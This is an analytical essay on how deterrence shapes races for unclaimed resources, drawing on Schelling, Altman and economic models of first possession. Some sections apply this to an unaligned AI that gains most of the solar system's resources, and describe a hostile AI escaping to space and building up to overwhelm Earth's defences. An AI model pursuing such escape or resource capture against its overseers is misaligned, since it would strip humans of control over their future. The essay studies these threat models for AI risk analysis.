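# Competition for unclaimed resources when existing holdings are protected by deterrence

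## Background: safe holdings and unclaimed resources

Deterrence prevents an action by threat. It may keep rivals that can seriously harm each other from taking each other's holdings, but it doesn't settle who gets resources that nobody holds yet. Rivals who dare not attack each other can still compete for unclaimed land, the ocean floor, orbits or asteroids, and that competition can change their relative standing as much as a war would. The same problem comes up in writing on artificial intelligence (AI), where the unclaimed resources are those of the solar system and beyond, and one competitor may be an AI system whose goals humans do not share.

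In a simple example, two parties live in a world with 100 units of resources, of which the incumbent holds 99 and the newcomer holds 1. Each can defend itself or retaliate well enough that neither will ever attack, so these holdings do not change. Neither party controls another 1,000 units that lie outside this world. The two race to claim these units and together take all of them.

| Newcomer's part of the outside units | Newcomer ends with | Incumbent ends with | Newcomer's share of the total |
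|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 1,089 | 1% |
| 50% | 501 | 599 | about 46% |
| 90% | 901 | 199 | about 82% |

In the bottom row, no party loses any resources. The incumbent doubles its holdings, but its share of all resources falls from 99% to 18%. That is fine if it only cares about keeping its original 99 units, but if it cares about who shapes the future, it has lost most of its influence.

If the newcomer takes a fraction f of U unclaimed units, its final share of all resources is (1 + fU) / (100 + U). With 1,000 unclaimed units, it needs about 55% of them to hold a majority of the total. As U grows, the original holdings matter less and the newcomer's share approaches f. With a million unclaimed units split evenly, the newcomer ends with 49.995% of the total, so its initial 99-to-1 disadvantage has almost no effect beyond its influence on f. Space is the extreme case because nearly all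 of its resources are unclaimed.

### What deterrence protects

A party's holdings are the territory and assets that it already controls and that others recognise as its own or are afraid to take. For example, neighbours may respect a border because they accept it as lawful or because an army defends it.

The army can deter an attack in two ways. *What Deters and Why* (2018), a RAND Corporation study of how states prevent attacks on their allies, sets out the standard distinction between denial and punishment. Deterrence by denial means having enough capability to make the attack fail, usually by keeping enough force on the spot to rule out a quick and easy grab. In its pure form, it is hard to tell from plain defence. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to retaliate afterwards, possibly somewhere else, so that even a successful attack would leave the attacker worse off. Some of the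 classic theorists thought denial was more persuasive because a rival can see forces in place but has to guess whether the other side would carry out a punishment. Most actual policies combine the two.

In the 99-and-1 case, the kind of deterrence does not matter as long as it works. It starts to matter at the edge of the holdings, because an incumbent can station forces on its 99 units but has none on the 1,000 unclaimed units.

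### Three things people call unclaimed

Unclaimed resources, or the frontier, are resources not yet controlled by any party able to defend them. This definition is based on power, regardless of rights, and covers three quite different situations.

Some resources have no owner and no rules about taking them. International lawyers of the colonial period called such land *terra nullius*, territory belonging to no one, which a state could acquire simply by occupying it. The sunlight available in orbit around the Sun is close to a present-day example. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on who might come to control the solar system, argues that every step towards capturing sunlight on a vast scale (mining asteroids, building collectors, gathering the light) already has legal precedent.

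Other resources have no owner but are subject to rules. The United Nations' *Principles Governing the Area*, a section of the Convention on the Law of the Sea, cover the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction. No state may claim sovereignty over any part of it, and no state, company or person may appropriate it. Rights in its minerals belong to mankind as a whole, and an international Authority acts on mankind's behalf. The Outer Space Treaty, as published by the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), allows all states to explore and use outer space freely, but no state may appropriate it by claiming sovereignty, by use, by occupation or by any other means. Unlike the seabed rules, the treaty sets up no authority to share anything out. A ban on owning a place does not set how much anyone may take from it, so sunlight in space is still more or less open to whoever gets there.

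Some land is inhabited by people who cannot keep a stronger power out. In *Western Sahara* (1975), the International Court of Justice found unanimously that the territory was not *terra nullius* when Spain began to colonise it in 1884. The inhabitants were largely nomadic, but they had a social and political organisation and chiefs competent to represent them. By the state practice of the time, a power gained sovereignty over such land through agreements with local rulers, not by occupation. Spain itself had proclaimed a protectorate on the basis of agreements with the chiefs. Western Sahara still became a Spanish colony. Its inhabitants had claims but lacked the means to enforce them against Spain, so the land was "unclaimed" only from the point of view of the rival powers, each of which saw that no other power was defending it.

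A race can break out over any of the three, but taking sunlight breaks no rule, mining the seabed without permission does, and taking inhabited land dispossesses the people who live there.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

In the AI version of the case, the newcomer is an unaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its makers and other humans do not share. The incumbent is humanity, along with any aligned AI systems it has, which act on behalf of the humans they serve.

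The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used almost the same numbers in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagined unaligned AI controlling 1% of the world's resources and humans controlling the other 99%. One might hope that humans would then end up with about 99% of the universe's resources as well. That hope rests on the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains about as much. The name comes from a game theory proof that the second player in certain symmetric games has no winning strategy, because the first player could copy it.

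The strategy-stealing assumption implies the outcome in the top row of the table, where the newcomer starts with 1% and takes 1% of the frontier.

Humans are supposed to match the AI's *flexible* influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to use it for. Money, energy, territory and secure control of an organisation are flexible, and a factory that can make only one product is much less so. Christiano needs the qualifier because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI with a fixed goal can start turning matter into whatever it values, but humans have to gather resources and keep them convertible while they decide what they want. The assumption therefore includes a claim that they lose little by doing so. In the comments, Christiano gives a rough example of an instruction for an aligned system: make me money, then make sure that I stay in control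 of the company and its profits.

The assumption also covers only influence. Wei Dai observed that people in the debate, himself included, kept sliding from the claim that humans can get a similar amount of influence to the broader claim that things will therefore turn out acceptably. The broader claim doesn't follow, because humans could hold 99% of everything and waste it. Only the first claim bears on who gets unclaimed resources. Dai also thought "assumption" was a poor word for something that Christiano and others were working to make true, and Christiano agreed that the research goal deserved a better name.

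### Taylor's symmetry argument

Christiano was building on Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, which provides the reason for expecting shares to persist. In Taylor's model, each of n players chooses an action, and the rules then divide a fixed total of 1 among them. The division can depend on all the actions and on some fact about the world that the players do not know. The game is symmetric if swapping players along with their actions only swaps their shares, so that no player's position is better than another's.

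Her main theorem concerns a coalition with at least (k−1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1. If the coalition knows the other players' policies, it has a policy that brings in at least (k−1)/k of the total on average, whatever the unknown fact is.

The proof can be illustrated with 100 players, 99 on the human side and one unaligned AI, so that k is 100. The AI follows some policy, which may be random. The humans split into 99 groups of one, and each group independently follows the same policy. Because the game is symmetric, each player expects a 1/100 share, which gives the AI 1% and the humans 99%. The humans don't need to know which strategies are good, because they copy the AI's. The groups also don't need to coordinate with each other in secret, which Taylor emphasizes because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

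The 99 to 1 split divides evenly, but the guarantee is weaker when the numbers do not. Suppose five players each put in a coin and name a colour, red or blue. Those who named the more popular colour lose their coins, which those who named the less popular colour divide. If everyone names the same colour, nothing happens. Two allied players name different colours. The other three do best by splitting two against one, but they still end up with only two and a half of the five coins, which is half the money for three-fifths of the players. This is exactly what the theorem guarantees them (k is 2 here), and a commenter under *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* noted that no better general guarantee is possible.

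Taylor describes a game in which each player picks one of k codes and only those who picked the majority's code share the prize. An allied majority can agree on a code at random, and an outsider has a one-in-k chance of guessing it. The model therefore guarantees a minimum payoff to the 99% side but nothing to the 1% minority. This result is, if anything, more favourable to humans than the top row of the table.

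All of this depends on symmetry and on being able to copy a rival, and Taylor acknowledges that copying is difficult. The humans need to know something about the rival's policy. A bigger problem is that the best way to gather resources depends on location. "Mine the nearest asteroid" means different things to parties in different places, so the humans would have to copy a general method for turning one's own situation into a plan. Taylor left open how anyone could learn that method by watching a rival. Her players also all move at once, so none has a head start. Christiano lists further ways in which the assumption can fail. The theorem is best read as a guide to where to look. If a newcomer with 1% is to take 50% or 90% of the frontier, something must make its position different from that of an equally sized slice of the incumbent.

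### Two questions and a premise

The 99-and-1 case combines two separate questions, whether deterrence moves competition to the frontier and who wins there. Rivals who cannot profit from attacking each other might race for open resources, but they might also trade, agree on a division, or not expand at all. If they do race, the larger party may claim resources in proportion to its size, which would leave each party's share of the total unchanged.

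*3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that if nobody comes to dominate Earth, the contest moves on to the Sun's energy, and whoever starts first has a large advantage. Tom Davidson, who works on AI and economic growth, replied in the comments that there may be so much room for growth on Earth that one party pulls decisively ahead without going to space. There would then be no stand-off for deterrence to maintain, and the party that had won on Earth would also get the unclaimed resources in space.

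That objection challenges the premise that existing holdings are safe. The argument about AI assumes they are, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Deterrence between states has often failed. *What Deters and Why* cites Japan's decision for war in 1941 as a leading case of an aggressor going ahead despite powerful evidence of the risks. The study covers only states, so it offers no direct evidence about how an AI system would respond to threats. Even among states, deterrence over AI is unsettled. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by being ready to sabotage any project that gets close, a scheme they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *To MAIM or Not to MAIM* calls it the best attempt so far at an international deterrence framework for AI, but argues that it starts to break down on closer inspection,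 especially when compared with nuclear deterrence.

The premise also protects both sides, so the incumbent cannot use its enormous superiority to remove the newcomer's 1 unit. In Christiano's example, this means humans cannot shut the unaligned system down. Anyone who thinks humans could do this has no reason to worry about the bottom row of the table.

Existing holdings may not stay safe. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* describes defensive AI systems that answer to police forces, armies and governments, which may have no mandate to settle space. A hostile AI that escapes there could build up until it can overwhelm Earth's defences, perhaps with a giant laser or a redirected asteroid. One reader replied that large structures in space are fragile and that a defender on Earth could destroy such a laser with few resources, at least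 early on. The author accepted much of this but answered that the AI could build further out. In the table, the newcomer goes from 1 unit against the incumbent's 99 to 901 against 199, and deterrence that worked at first may no longer work by then. The argument about AI is conditional on deterrence still working, in which case humans could keep everything they own but lose most of the future. If deterrence fails, they could lose their existing holdings too.

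## Why threats protect holdings better than unclaimed resources

Rivals have better reason to believe a threat over what a party already holds than over what it merely hopes to get. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) summarized what a dozen years of American debate had taught about threats. A threat deters only if it is credible, meaning that the target expects the other side to carry it out, and its credibility may depend on how much carrying it out would harm the side that makes it. Rivals have reason to doubt a government's threat if carrying it out would ruin that government.

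In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling divided the world, very roughly, into the homeland and everything "abroad". He wrote that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt they would defend France. Threats to fight for the homeland are credible even if no one states them, while governments have to work to make threats to fight for other places credible.

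### Lines, stakes and first moves

Schelling's Cold War cases suggest that a threat is easiest to believe when both sides can see the line the rival must not cross, the defender would lose a great deal by giving way, and the rival has to make the first violent move.

West Berlin met all of these conditions. Its 12,000 Allied troops, 7,000 of them American, could not have stopped the Soviet army, but Schelling wrote that they could die in a way that guaranteed the fighting would not end there. Strategists call such a force a tripwire. West Berlin was also small and sharply bounded, so the Allies could not overlook even a minor encroachment. Their commitment to the city as a whole was vaguer, so when the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, Western governments chose to interpret their obligations as not requiring force.

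Unclaimed areas rarely have such a line. A government can announce that no rival may mine beyond a certain point in the asteroid belt, but nobody has ever respected or guarded that boundary. The stakes are also lower, because a party that fails to get a distant parcel keeps everything it already had. Even property that a state clearly owns loses some protection outside the state's territory. Schelling thought that if the Soviet Union put nuclear weapons in orbit and the United States shot at them, the results might be serious, but not the same as if it had fired at missiles on Soviet soil.

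Who has to move first matters because neither side wants a war. Schelling borrowed a legal doctrine, the "last clear chance", under which the party that could still have prevented an accident bears the blame for it. In a confrontation, the advantage often goes to the side that has arranged things so that only its opponent can still avoid a collision. He retold a story about the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who supposedly said that Berlin was not worth a war. Someone reminded him that this was true for him too. He agreed, but said that the West would have to be the one to cross a frontier.

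A newcomer to unclaimed ground crosses nobody's border, and a party that objects may have to shoot first. Once the newcomer has people and equipment in place, it starts to gain the defender's advantage. Schelling describes the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 this way. Ten or twelve thousand troops arrived before any Soviet force had moved, so any significant Soviet intervention in the area would have risked a direct clash with them. As he put it, it is harder to retreat than not to land in the first place. Threats over unclaimed ground therefore tend to favour whoever arrives first, which gives everyone a reason to hurry.

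### Deterrence and compellence

Schelling coined the word "compellence" for a threat meant to make a rival do something, such as leave, as distinct from deterrence, which is meant to keep a rival from starting something. A driver who parks across a road deters other drivers, because they would have to choose to hit the car. Making the parked driver move is harder, because another driver has to come at the car so fast that he can no longer stop and only the parked driver can prevent the crash.

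A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, and the tripwire usually shows which line the rival must not cross. A compellent threat needs a deadline, because without one the rival can keep putting off compliance. It must also specify how far the rival has to withdraw, and the rival must believe that withdrawing will not bring another demand. To compel a rival, the threatening side usually has to start inflicting harm and continue until the rival gives in.

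An incumbent on a frontier can try to deter a rival from coming, but once the rival has arrived, the incumbent has to get it to leave, which is harder to do with threats.

Compellence sometimes works. In June 1945, French forces occupied a province in northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew, and the French complied. They depended completely on those supplies, so Truman could apply pressure without using force. He could not have put the same pressure on a settlement that could feed and equip itself.

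### What is worth a war

Suppose that each side would lose 100 units of value by fighting a war and has an even chance of winning it. A defender whose holdings are worth 1,000 can give them up or fight. Fighting would save 500 on average while losing 100, so the defender will fight, and its rival should expect it to. Fighting over an unclaimed parcel worth 20 would gain only 10 on average and still lose 100, so a threat to fight over it is a bluff, and a rival who can make the same calculation will know that. With these numbers, a war is worth fighting only for a prize worth more than 200.

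A credible threat may still fail to protect the holdings, because the attacker must also stand to lose enough if it is defeated. Suppose the rival also values the holdings at 1,000 and risks only the 100 it would spend on the war. An even chance of winning is then worth 500 to the rival too, so it will attack even though it is sure that the defender will fight. If a defeated attacker would also lose 1,000 of its own, the expected gain and loss cancel out, leaving an expected loss of the 100 spent on the war.

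The defender could try to protect the parcels by linking them. If giving up one parcel meant giving up 50, the stake would be 1,000 again and the threat would be as credible as a threat to defend the holdings. With these numbers, linking 11 parcels would be enough to make the threat credible. Schelling thought American commitments worked much like this. He argued that the United States had to react in one place so that the Soviets would believe it would react in another. If it let them have California, it could not convince them that it would defend Oregon or Texas.

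Such links are hard to create. Schelling warned that a country can be exceptionally concerned about only so many things, and that if Congress passed a solemn resolution for every small piece of the world, it would "cheapen the currency". The rival also has to believe that losing one parcel would change what the defender does about the rest. Everyone already regards a homeland as one thing, so its parts are linked in this way, unlike scattered parcels that the defender has never held. The example also assumes that gaining a parcel doesn't change the balance of power. If owning one made the rival stronger in the next dispute, keeping the rival out would be worth more than 20.

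### Small gains and the fait accompli

When no single parcel is worth a war, a rival can take parcels one at a time. Schelling calls this "salami tactics" and illustrates it with a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

In the example, the defender loses 20 each time it gives up a parcel. That is better than fighting, which would lose it 100 for an even chance of keeping the parcel. After giving up 11 parcels, it has lost 220, and it would have fought if the rival had tried to take all 11 at once. Each concession still made sense on its own if the defender believed it could stop the next one.

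Such tactics can backfire. Schelling argued that the Soviets kept adding to their presence in Cuba without realising that American patience had a limit, which they reached in the missile crisis of 1962. He also suggested that small grabs may be less tempting when the defender has a reputation for sometimes overreacting.

One side can also take a limited gain quickly, in one bold step instead of many small ones, and leave the other side to accept it or escalate. This is called a fait accompli. In 2014, for example, Russia occupied and annexed Crimea instead of threatening to attack Ukraine unless it gave up the peninsula. Russia was betting that this would not start a war.

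*By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), by the political scientist Dan Altman, compares all "land grabs" since 1918 with the cases in which a state gave up territory in response to a public threat. Between 1918 and 2016, states seized territory by fait accompli 112 times, while only 13 public threats led a state to give up territory. States that gained land in these ways mostly took it first, which left their opponents with the harder task of making them leave.

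The comparison counts only gains, so it does not show how often either method succeeds when a state tries it. It also omits land that changed hands after private threats, and it cannot count land grabs that deterrence prevented. The data can therefore show where deterrence failed but not how often it worked.

Altman (2020) used a new, more comprehensive dataset to study how attempts at conquest changed in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*. Before 1945, states attempting conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war. They have increasingly chosen areas with few inhabitants and no garrison, where a seizure is less likely to provoke a war. Altman concludes that the constraint is on aggression likely to cause a war, and that changing borders in itself is less restricted than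 many scholars had thought.

Seizing such places is still risky. Altman's later book, *Taking Territory*, draws on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to Dartmouth's Dickey Center (2026). He argues there that miscalculated faits accomplis set off many of the wars since 1945.

The location of the seized land fits Schelling's point about visible lines. In his dissertation, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), Altman found that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 took place on islands between two countries' core territories or in places where the border was ambiguous. A state could make gains there with less risk of war.

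The grey areas were often not an unclaimed frontier, since another state had a claim to the land or already held it. Most of Altman's cases also involve small islands, rugged and thinly populated land, or covert infiltration, as noted in a discussion of his work in the defence publication War on the Rocks. The data are good evidence that states probe the weakly protected edges of each other's holdings, but weaker evidence about a race for something enormously valuable that nobody owns.

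In slides for the research firm NSI (2018), Altman argued that being able to deter an all-out attack does not mean being able to deter a fait accompli, and that tripwires are often the best remedy. He added that placing a tripwire can itself be a provocation, or even a fait accompli. This is a particular problem on unclaimed ground, where a garrison sent to keep a rival out looks much like an attempt to take the place.

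### The stability-instability paradox

In *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror* (1965), the political scientist Glenn Snyder suggested that the more certain two nuclear powers are that neither will start an all-out nuclear war, the safer they may feel fighting smaller wars. This was an early version of what scholars now call the stability-instability paradox. But Snyder also thought that states might avoid small clashes for fear that these would escalate.

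The fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999 shows both effects. The two countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before. Pakistani troops then occupied mountain posts that Indian soldiers had left for the winter, on India's side of the line dividing Kashmir. India fought to retake the posts but did not let its forces cross the line.

Statistical tests have produced conflicting results. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009), Robert Rauchhaus compared pairs of states and found that when both had nuclear weapons, they were far less likely to go to war but took more risks in lesser disputes. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reanalysed the question with different statistical methods. They noted that Rauchhaus's results implied that such pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war.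 They found that two nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars and were neither more nor less prone to low-level conflict.

There have been so few pairs of nuclear-armed rivals that a single war can change the estimates a great deal. The paradox remains plausible but unproven. Even if it holds, it concerns limited violence between rivals, and a race to an empty asteroid need not involve any violence.

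### Does safety at home push rivals to the frontier?

The argument that threats protect holdings better than they protect unclaimed resources rests on a simple model of displacement. A party that wants to expand compares the gain with the expected penalty at each place it could go. In the table, the expander keeps whatever it takes but loses 100 if its rival fights.

| Target | Value | Chance that the rival fights | Expected penalty | Net gain |
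|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the rival's holdings, weak deterrence | 60 | 30% | 30 | +30 |
| The same part, strong deterrence | 60 | 90% | 90 | −30 |
| An unclaimed parcel | 20 | 5% | 5 | +15 |

When deterrence is weak, the expander does best by seizing part of its rival's holdings. If the rival strengthens its deterrence, the expander does better by claiming unclaimed resources instead, even though nothing about those resources has changed.

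Deterrence diverts an expander from existing holdings to unclaimed resources only if the expander cannot pursue both. When deterrence is weak, both targets are profitable, so a party with enough ships and money would go after both from the start. Making the holdings safer would then stop the attack without intensifying the race for unclaimed resources. The expander must also regard unclaimed resources as an acceptable substitute. A government that wants a particular province because its own people live there will not accept a piece of the seabed instead.

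Research on why states seize land raises doubts about that last condition. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the material or ethnic value of disputed land largely fails to explain why states have tried to seize it since 1945. They think that states more often seize territory to be seen doing it, and that the career incentives of military officers are often the cause. Prestige could be counted as part of the land's value, but a state may not be able to gain the prestige it would win in a quarrel with a neighbour by claiming empty land.

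Altman finds that large conquests have become rarer, while seizures of small, lightly populated and undefended places have not declined. This pattern suggests displacement but does not establish it. If states had moved their effort from large targets to small ones, the number of small seizures should have risen. The same pattern could appear if states had given up on large conquests and kept making small ones as before.

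States have also competed for frontiers when their existing holdings were not safe. In the eighteenth century, Britain and France competed for North America and India while European powers repeatedly invaded each other, and the Seven Years' War was fought both in Europe and overseas. The partition of Africa fits the displacement story better because the European powers were at peace with each other at the time, though that peace may not have caused the race for territory.

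Safe holdings and competition for unclaimed resources may also have a common cause. The Soviet rocket that launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957 was a version of the R-7 intercontinental missile. The same technology let the Soviet Union threaten the American homeland and reach space. Deterrence and the space race would therefore have grown together even if neither had influenced the other.

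Rivals have also left frontiers alone. The last American astronauts left the Moon in December 1972, the same year the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting strategic arms. Nuclear deterrence between them continued, but neither sent anyone to the Moon for the rest of the Cold War because the trip was expensive and brought little that either could use. In the table's terms, the frontier no longer offered a net gain. Neither Egypt nor Sudan claims Bir Tawil, a patch of desert between them. Each prefers a border that gives it the more valuable Hala'ib Triangle nearby, and claiming Bir Tawil would mean accepting the border that gives Hala'ib to the other.

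States have continued to attack land that others hold. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, although Britain had nuclear weapons and kept a small force of marines on the islands. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and Russia began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Kuwait and Ukraine had neither nuclear weapons nor a treaty obliging a nuclear power to fight for them, so the attacks on them fit the account of credibility given above. But these attacks also show that recognised ownership is not enough to make holdings safe.

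A good test of displacement would need a case where something made holdings safer without changing how easy the frontier was to reach. The closest evidence may be another finding from Bell and Miller, that two states were more prone to low-level conflict when only one of them had nuclear weapons, apparently because nuclear states take on wider interests after they get the bomb. This is what we would expect if displacement were occurring, but a state that has just built nuclear weapons is often growing stronger in other ways too, which could widen its interests by itself.

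The availability of unclaimed resources could also affect how well threats protect holdings. Schelling observed that a threat may work better if the opponent has a tolerable alternative and does not feel trapped. Unclaimed resources can be that alternative. In the table's example, if the chance that the rival fights for its holdings were 50%, attacking them would bring the expander a net gain of 10, but it would still prefer the 15 it could get on the frontier. Once the last unclaimed parcel was gone, attacking the holdings would be its best remaining option, even though the rival's threat was as strong as before.

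## How races for unowned resources work

Rivals have a reason to race for unclaimed ground because whoever occupies it first can often keep it. Economists have studied such races mostly within countries, among farmers, fishermen and inventors. Their models explain why racers stake claims too early and which racer tends to win.

### First possession and who enforces it

First possession is the rule that an unowned thing belongs to whoever first takes control of it. *Property Law* (Lueck and Miceli 2004) describes it as the dominant way of establishing rights in both custom and law. A hunter owns the pheasant he shoots, and the first satellite operators to occupy positions in geosynchronous orbit acquired them in much the same way.

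First possession only works as a rule if someone is strong enough to protect the first arrival. For this reason, the economist David Haddock, in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* (1986), called it a civilised form of "mightiest possession", which he argued explains much more of history. The Normans knew the Saxons had been in England before them and did not care, just as the Saxons had not cared about the Britons. American Indians were on their land first, but the legal authorities did not recognise them as its owners.

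Rival powers have no court or police above them, but deterrence can partly fill that role. If neither side dares to attack the other's holdings, and newly occupied ground soon counts as part of those holdings, then whoever arrives first gets something close to legal title. As Haddock saw, when a government can enrich itself by declaring that it owns unoccupied land, other governments will compete to do the same, and force still decides who succeeds.

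### Why racers claim too early

Haddock adapted an example from Yoram Barzel, an economist who published a model of the timing of inventions in 1968. A farmer in the East earns 200 a year from his labour and equipment. The amount he could earn on an empty plot in the West rises by 10 every year and will reach 200 in year t, so he should stay in the East until then.

But other farmers want the plot too. Moving one year early costs only 10 and secures all the extra income after year t, so somebody will do it. Another farmer, expecting this, would move two years early, and so on. At a discount rate of 10%, meaning that 110 next year is worth 100 today, someone will settle the plot ten years early, when it yields only 100. The losses before year t then exactly cancel the gains after it, so opening up the West makes the farmers no richer.

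Economists call this rent dissipation, the loss of a resource's value through the costs of racing to claim it. Dean Lueck applied the idea to property law in 1995, and Lueck and Miceli restate his model. An asset would yield v·e^(gt) a year to its owner, where v is the yield today and g is its growth rate. Claiming the asset costs C once and secures the yield forever. The discount rate r is higher than g, since otherwise the asset would be infinitely valuable. For someone who claims at time T, the claim is worth this much today:

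v·e^(−(r−g)T) / (r−g) − C·e^(−rT)

The first term is the value of all the yields from T onwards, and the second is the cost of the claim.

A party with no rivals can choose T freely. Waiting another year gives up that year's yield but saves rC, a year's interest on the claiming cost, so the best time to claim is when the yearly yield reaches rC. Identical rivals claim earlier, because each tries to claim just before the others as long as the claim is worth more than it costs. One of them therefore claims as soon as it would break even, which is when the yearly yield reaches (r−g)C.

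Suppose that v is 1, g is 3%, r is 5% and C is 100. A party without rivals waits until the asset yields 5 a year, which takes 54 years, and the claim is worth about 10.3 today. Identical racers claim when it yields 2 a year, in year 23. The asset is then worth 100, which is also what the winner pays for it, so the net value is zero. The winner could not have gained by waiting, because a rival would have taken the asset.

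Faster growth makes this worse. If the growth rate g is 4% instead of 3%, the best time to claim is year 40, and the claim is worth about 53 today. But identical racers claim in year 0 and waste all of that value.

The model also explains why a frontier can stay unclaimed for a long time and then fill up quickly. Until the yield is high enough, a claim isn't worth making. Haddock pointed out that nobody owned the floor of the North Sea at the end of the Second World War, and that by 1986 it was one of the world's most active oil fields. He thought commercial mining might begin on the Moon within his lifetime.

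The prize in a race for undiscovered resources pays for the search. If a fifteenth-century king had announced that he would tax away all the profits from new lands, few of his subjects would have gone looking for them. Patents reward the first inventor for the same reason, though only for a limited time. This justification is much weaker for resources whose location is already known, such as the surface of the Moon.

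### Unequal racers

Now suppose one party can still claim the asset for 100, but its rival would have to pay 150. The rival would not break even until year 37, when the asset yields 3 a year. The party with the lower cost can therefore wait until just before then to claim the asset, and its claim is worth about 8 today. The table shows how the result changes with the rival's cost.

| Rival's claiming cost | When the cheaper party claims | Value it keeps |
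|---|---|---|
| 100 (identical racers) | Year 23 | 0 |
| 110 | Year 26 | 2.7 |
| 150 | Year 37 | 8.0 |
| 200 | Year 46 | 9.9 |
| 250 or more | Year 54 | 10.3 |

A 10% cost advantage saves about a quarter of the value. Once the rival's cost is 2.5 times as high, which is r/(r−g), the lower-cost party can act as if it had no rival.

Unequal racers waste less of the total value, but the stronger one takes the whole asset, so the weaker one gets nothing in every row of the table after the first.

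Lueck and Miceli cite models from the 1980s in which the waste disappears completely if the racers know each other's abilities. The weaker racer sees that it would lose and never enters. In the example, the stronger racer could then wait until year 54, but only if it could see its rival setting out and still get there first. If it could not, the rival would have reason to take the asset if it were still unclaimed after year 37.

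Parties can also race to become the stronger one. If the rival can buy the equipment that lowers the cost of claiming, the two are identical again and the waste returns, partly as spending on equipment. Lueck and Miceli doubt that buying equipment usually makes rivals completely identical, since talent and luck also affect costs. But they expect cost advantages to shrink over time as others copy the leader. An advantage is therefore worth most when the race ends before others can copy it.

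### Claiming a stock or capturing a flow

In the model so far, one claim secures the whole resource forever, but that isn't always possible. Lueck and Miceli use the American bison as an example. A rule could in principle have given the whole living herd (the stock) to the first person to claim it, but nobody could afford to guard a herd, so hunters owned only the animals they killed (the flow). This is the rule of capture, which also applies to much fishing and to oil that lies under several people's land.

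A race for a stock wastes effort before anyone owns the resource but leaves the resource intact. Under the rule of capture, people take too much, which can damage the resource.

Unrestricted entry can also eliminate the profit from a resource. Suppose that X boats on a fishing ground together catch fish worth 20X − X², and that each boat costs 4 to run. A single owner would send 8 boats and make a profit of 64. If anyone can fish, boats keep arriving until there are 16, when the average catch per boat is worth 4, equal to the cost of running it, and total profit is zero. Too many boats arrive because each one takes some of its catch from the others, and its owner ignores their loss.

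Two independent fleets would use about 10.7 boats in total, which is between these extremes, and make a combined profit of about 57. Ten fleets would make a combined profit of about 21. Two fleets waste only a ninth of the fishing ground's value, whereas two identical racers for a stock would waste all of its value. These figures cover only one season, and heavy fishing this year can leave fewer fish to breed for the next.

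How much people waste also depends on what counts as taking possession. Nineteenth-century Atlantic whalers usually owned a whale only while their harpoon held it fast. But the first crew to harpoon an aggressive sperm whale owned it even if it broke free, as long as they stayed in fresh pursuit. Lueck and Miceli argue that the law tends to recognise claims early, when making them still takes little effort and only a few people are in a position to do so. The colonial powers set a more demanding test of possession by requiring "effective occupation".

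A government that already owns the resource can avoid the race by holding an auction. Haddock favoured this, and the United States has more or less done it with mineral rights on its continental shelf. Bidders pay roughly what the surplus is worth, so they gain nothing by moving in early. Lueck and Miceli reply that auctions can be expensive too, because the state must survey the resource, police it and run the sale. Rivals on an international frontier would first have to agree on who is entitled to sell.

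### How much the larger effort wins

Most frontiers contain many parcels, so the stronger party may get a larger share without getting everything. Economists describe this with a contest function. If two parties put in efforts e1 and e2, the first party's share is:

share = e1^m / (e1^m + e2^m)

The exponent m, called the contest's decisiveness, measures how strongly the contest rewards greater effort. At m = 1, each party's share of the prize equals its share of the total effort, which is also how Lueck and Miceli divide the catch among users of an open resource. At m = 0, the parties split the prize equally regardless of effort. When m is very large, the party that makes slightly more effort takes almost everything, much as the claimant with lower costs does in the race for a single asset.

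Suppose the two parties with claiming costs of 100 and 150 each spend the same amount of money on a frontier with many parcels. The party with the lower cost then makes 60% of the total effort. It gets 60% of the parcels at m = 1, 69% at m = 2, 77% at m = 3 and 90% at an m of about 5.4.

Higher decisiveness (m) also makes a contest between equals more wasteful. If the prize is worth 100 and each side chooses its best spending given what the other spends, each spends 25 at m = 1 and 50 at m = 2. At m = 2, their combined spending equals the value of the prize.

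Several things raise m in practice, including economies of scale and choke points. When a party can use the same railway or launch site for a hundred claims at little more than the cost of using it for ten, the party with more claims pays less for each new one. A choke point lets a narrow win decide who gets a large area. In dry ranching country, for example, whoever held the only spring could control the grass for miles around.

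The outcome also depends on how easily the first arrivals can exclude latecomers. If they can hold what they take with little effort, a party that is slightly faster in the early rounds leaves its rival with only the remainder. Within a country, the law makes claims easy to hold. In an 1871 Connecticut case, a farmer raked manure from a public road into heaps and went home to fetch a cart. Another man took the heaps, and the court ruled that they still belonged to the farmer, even though he had not stood guard. On a frontier without courts, a party may have to guard each claim itself, which leaves less effort for making new ones and gives rivals more time to catch up.

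However decisive the contest is (whatever the value of m), the side that puts less effort into the frontier never gets more than half of it. A newcomer that holds 1 unit against an incumbent's 99 can therefore win most of the frontier only by putting more effort into it than the incumbent does.

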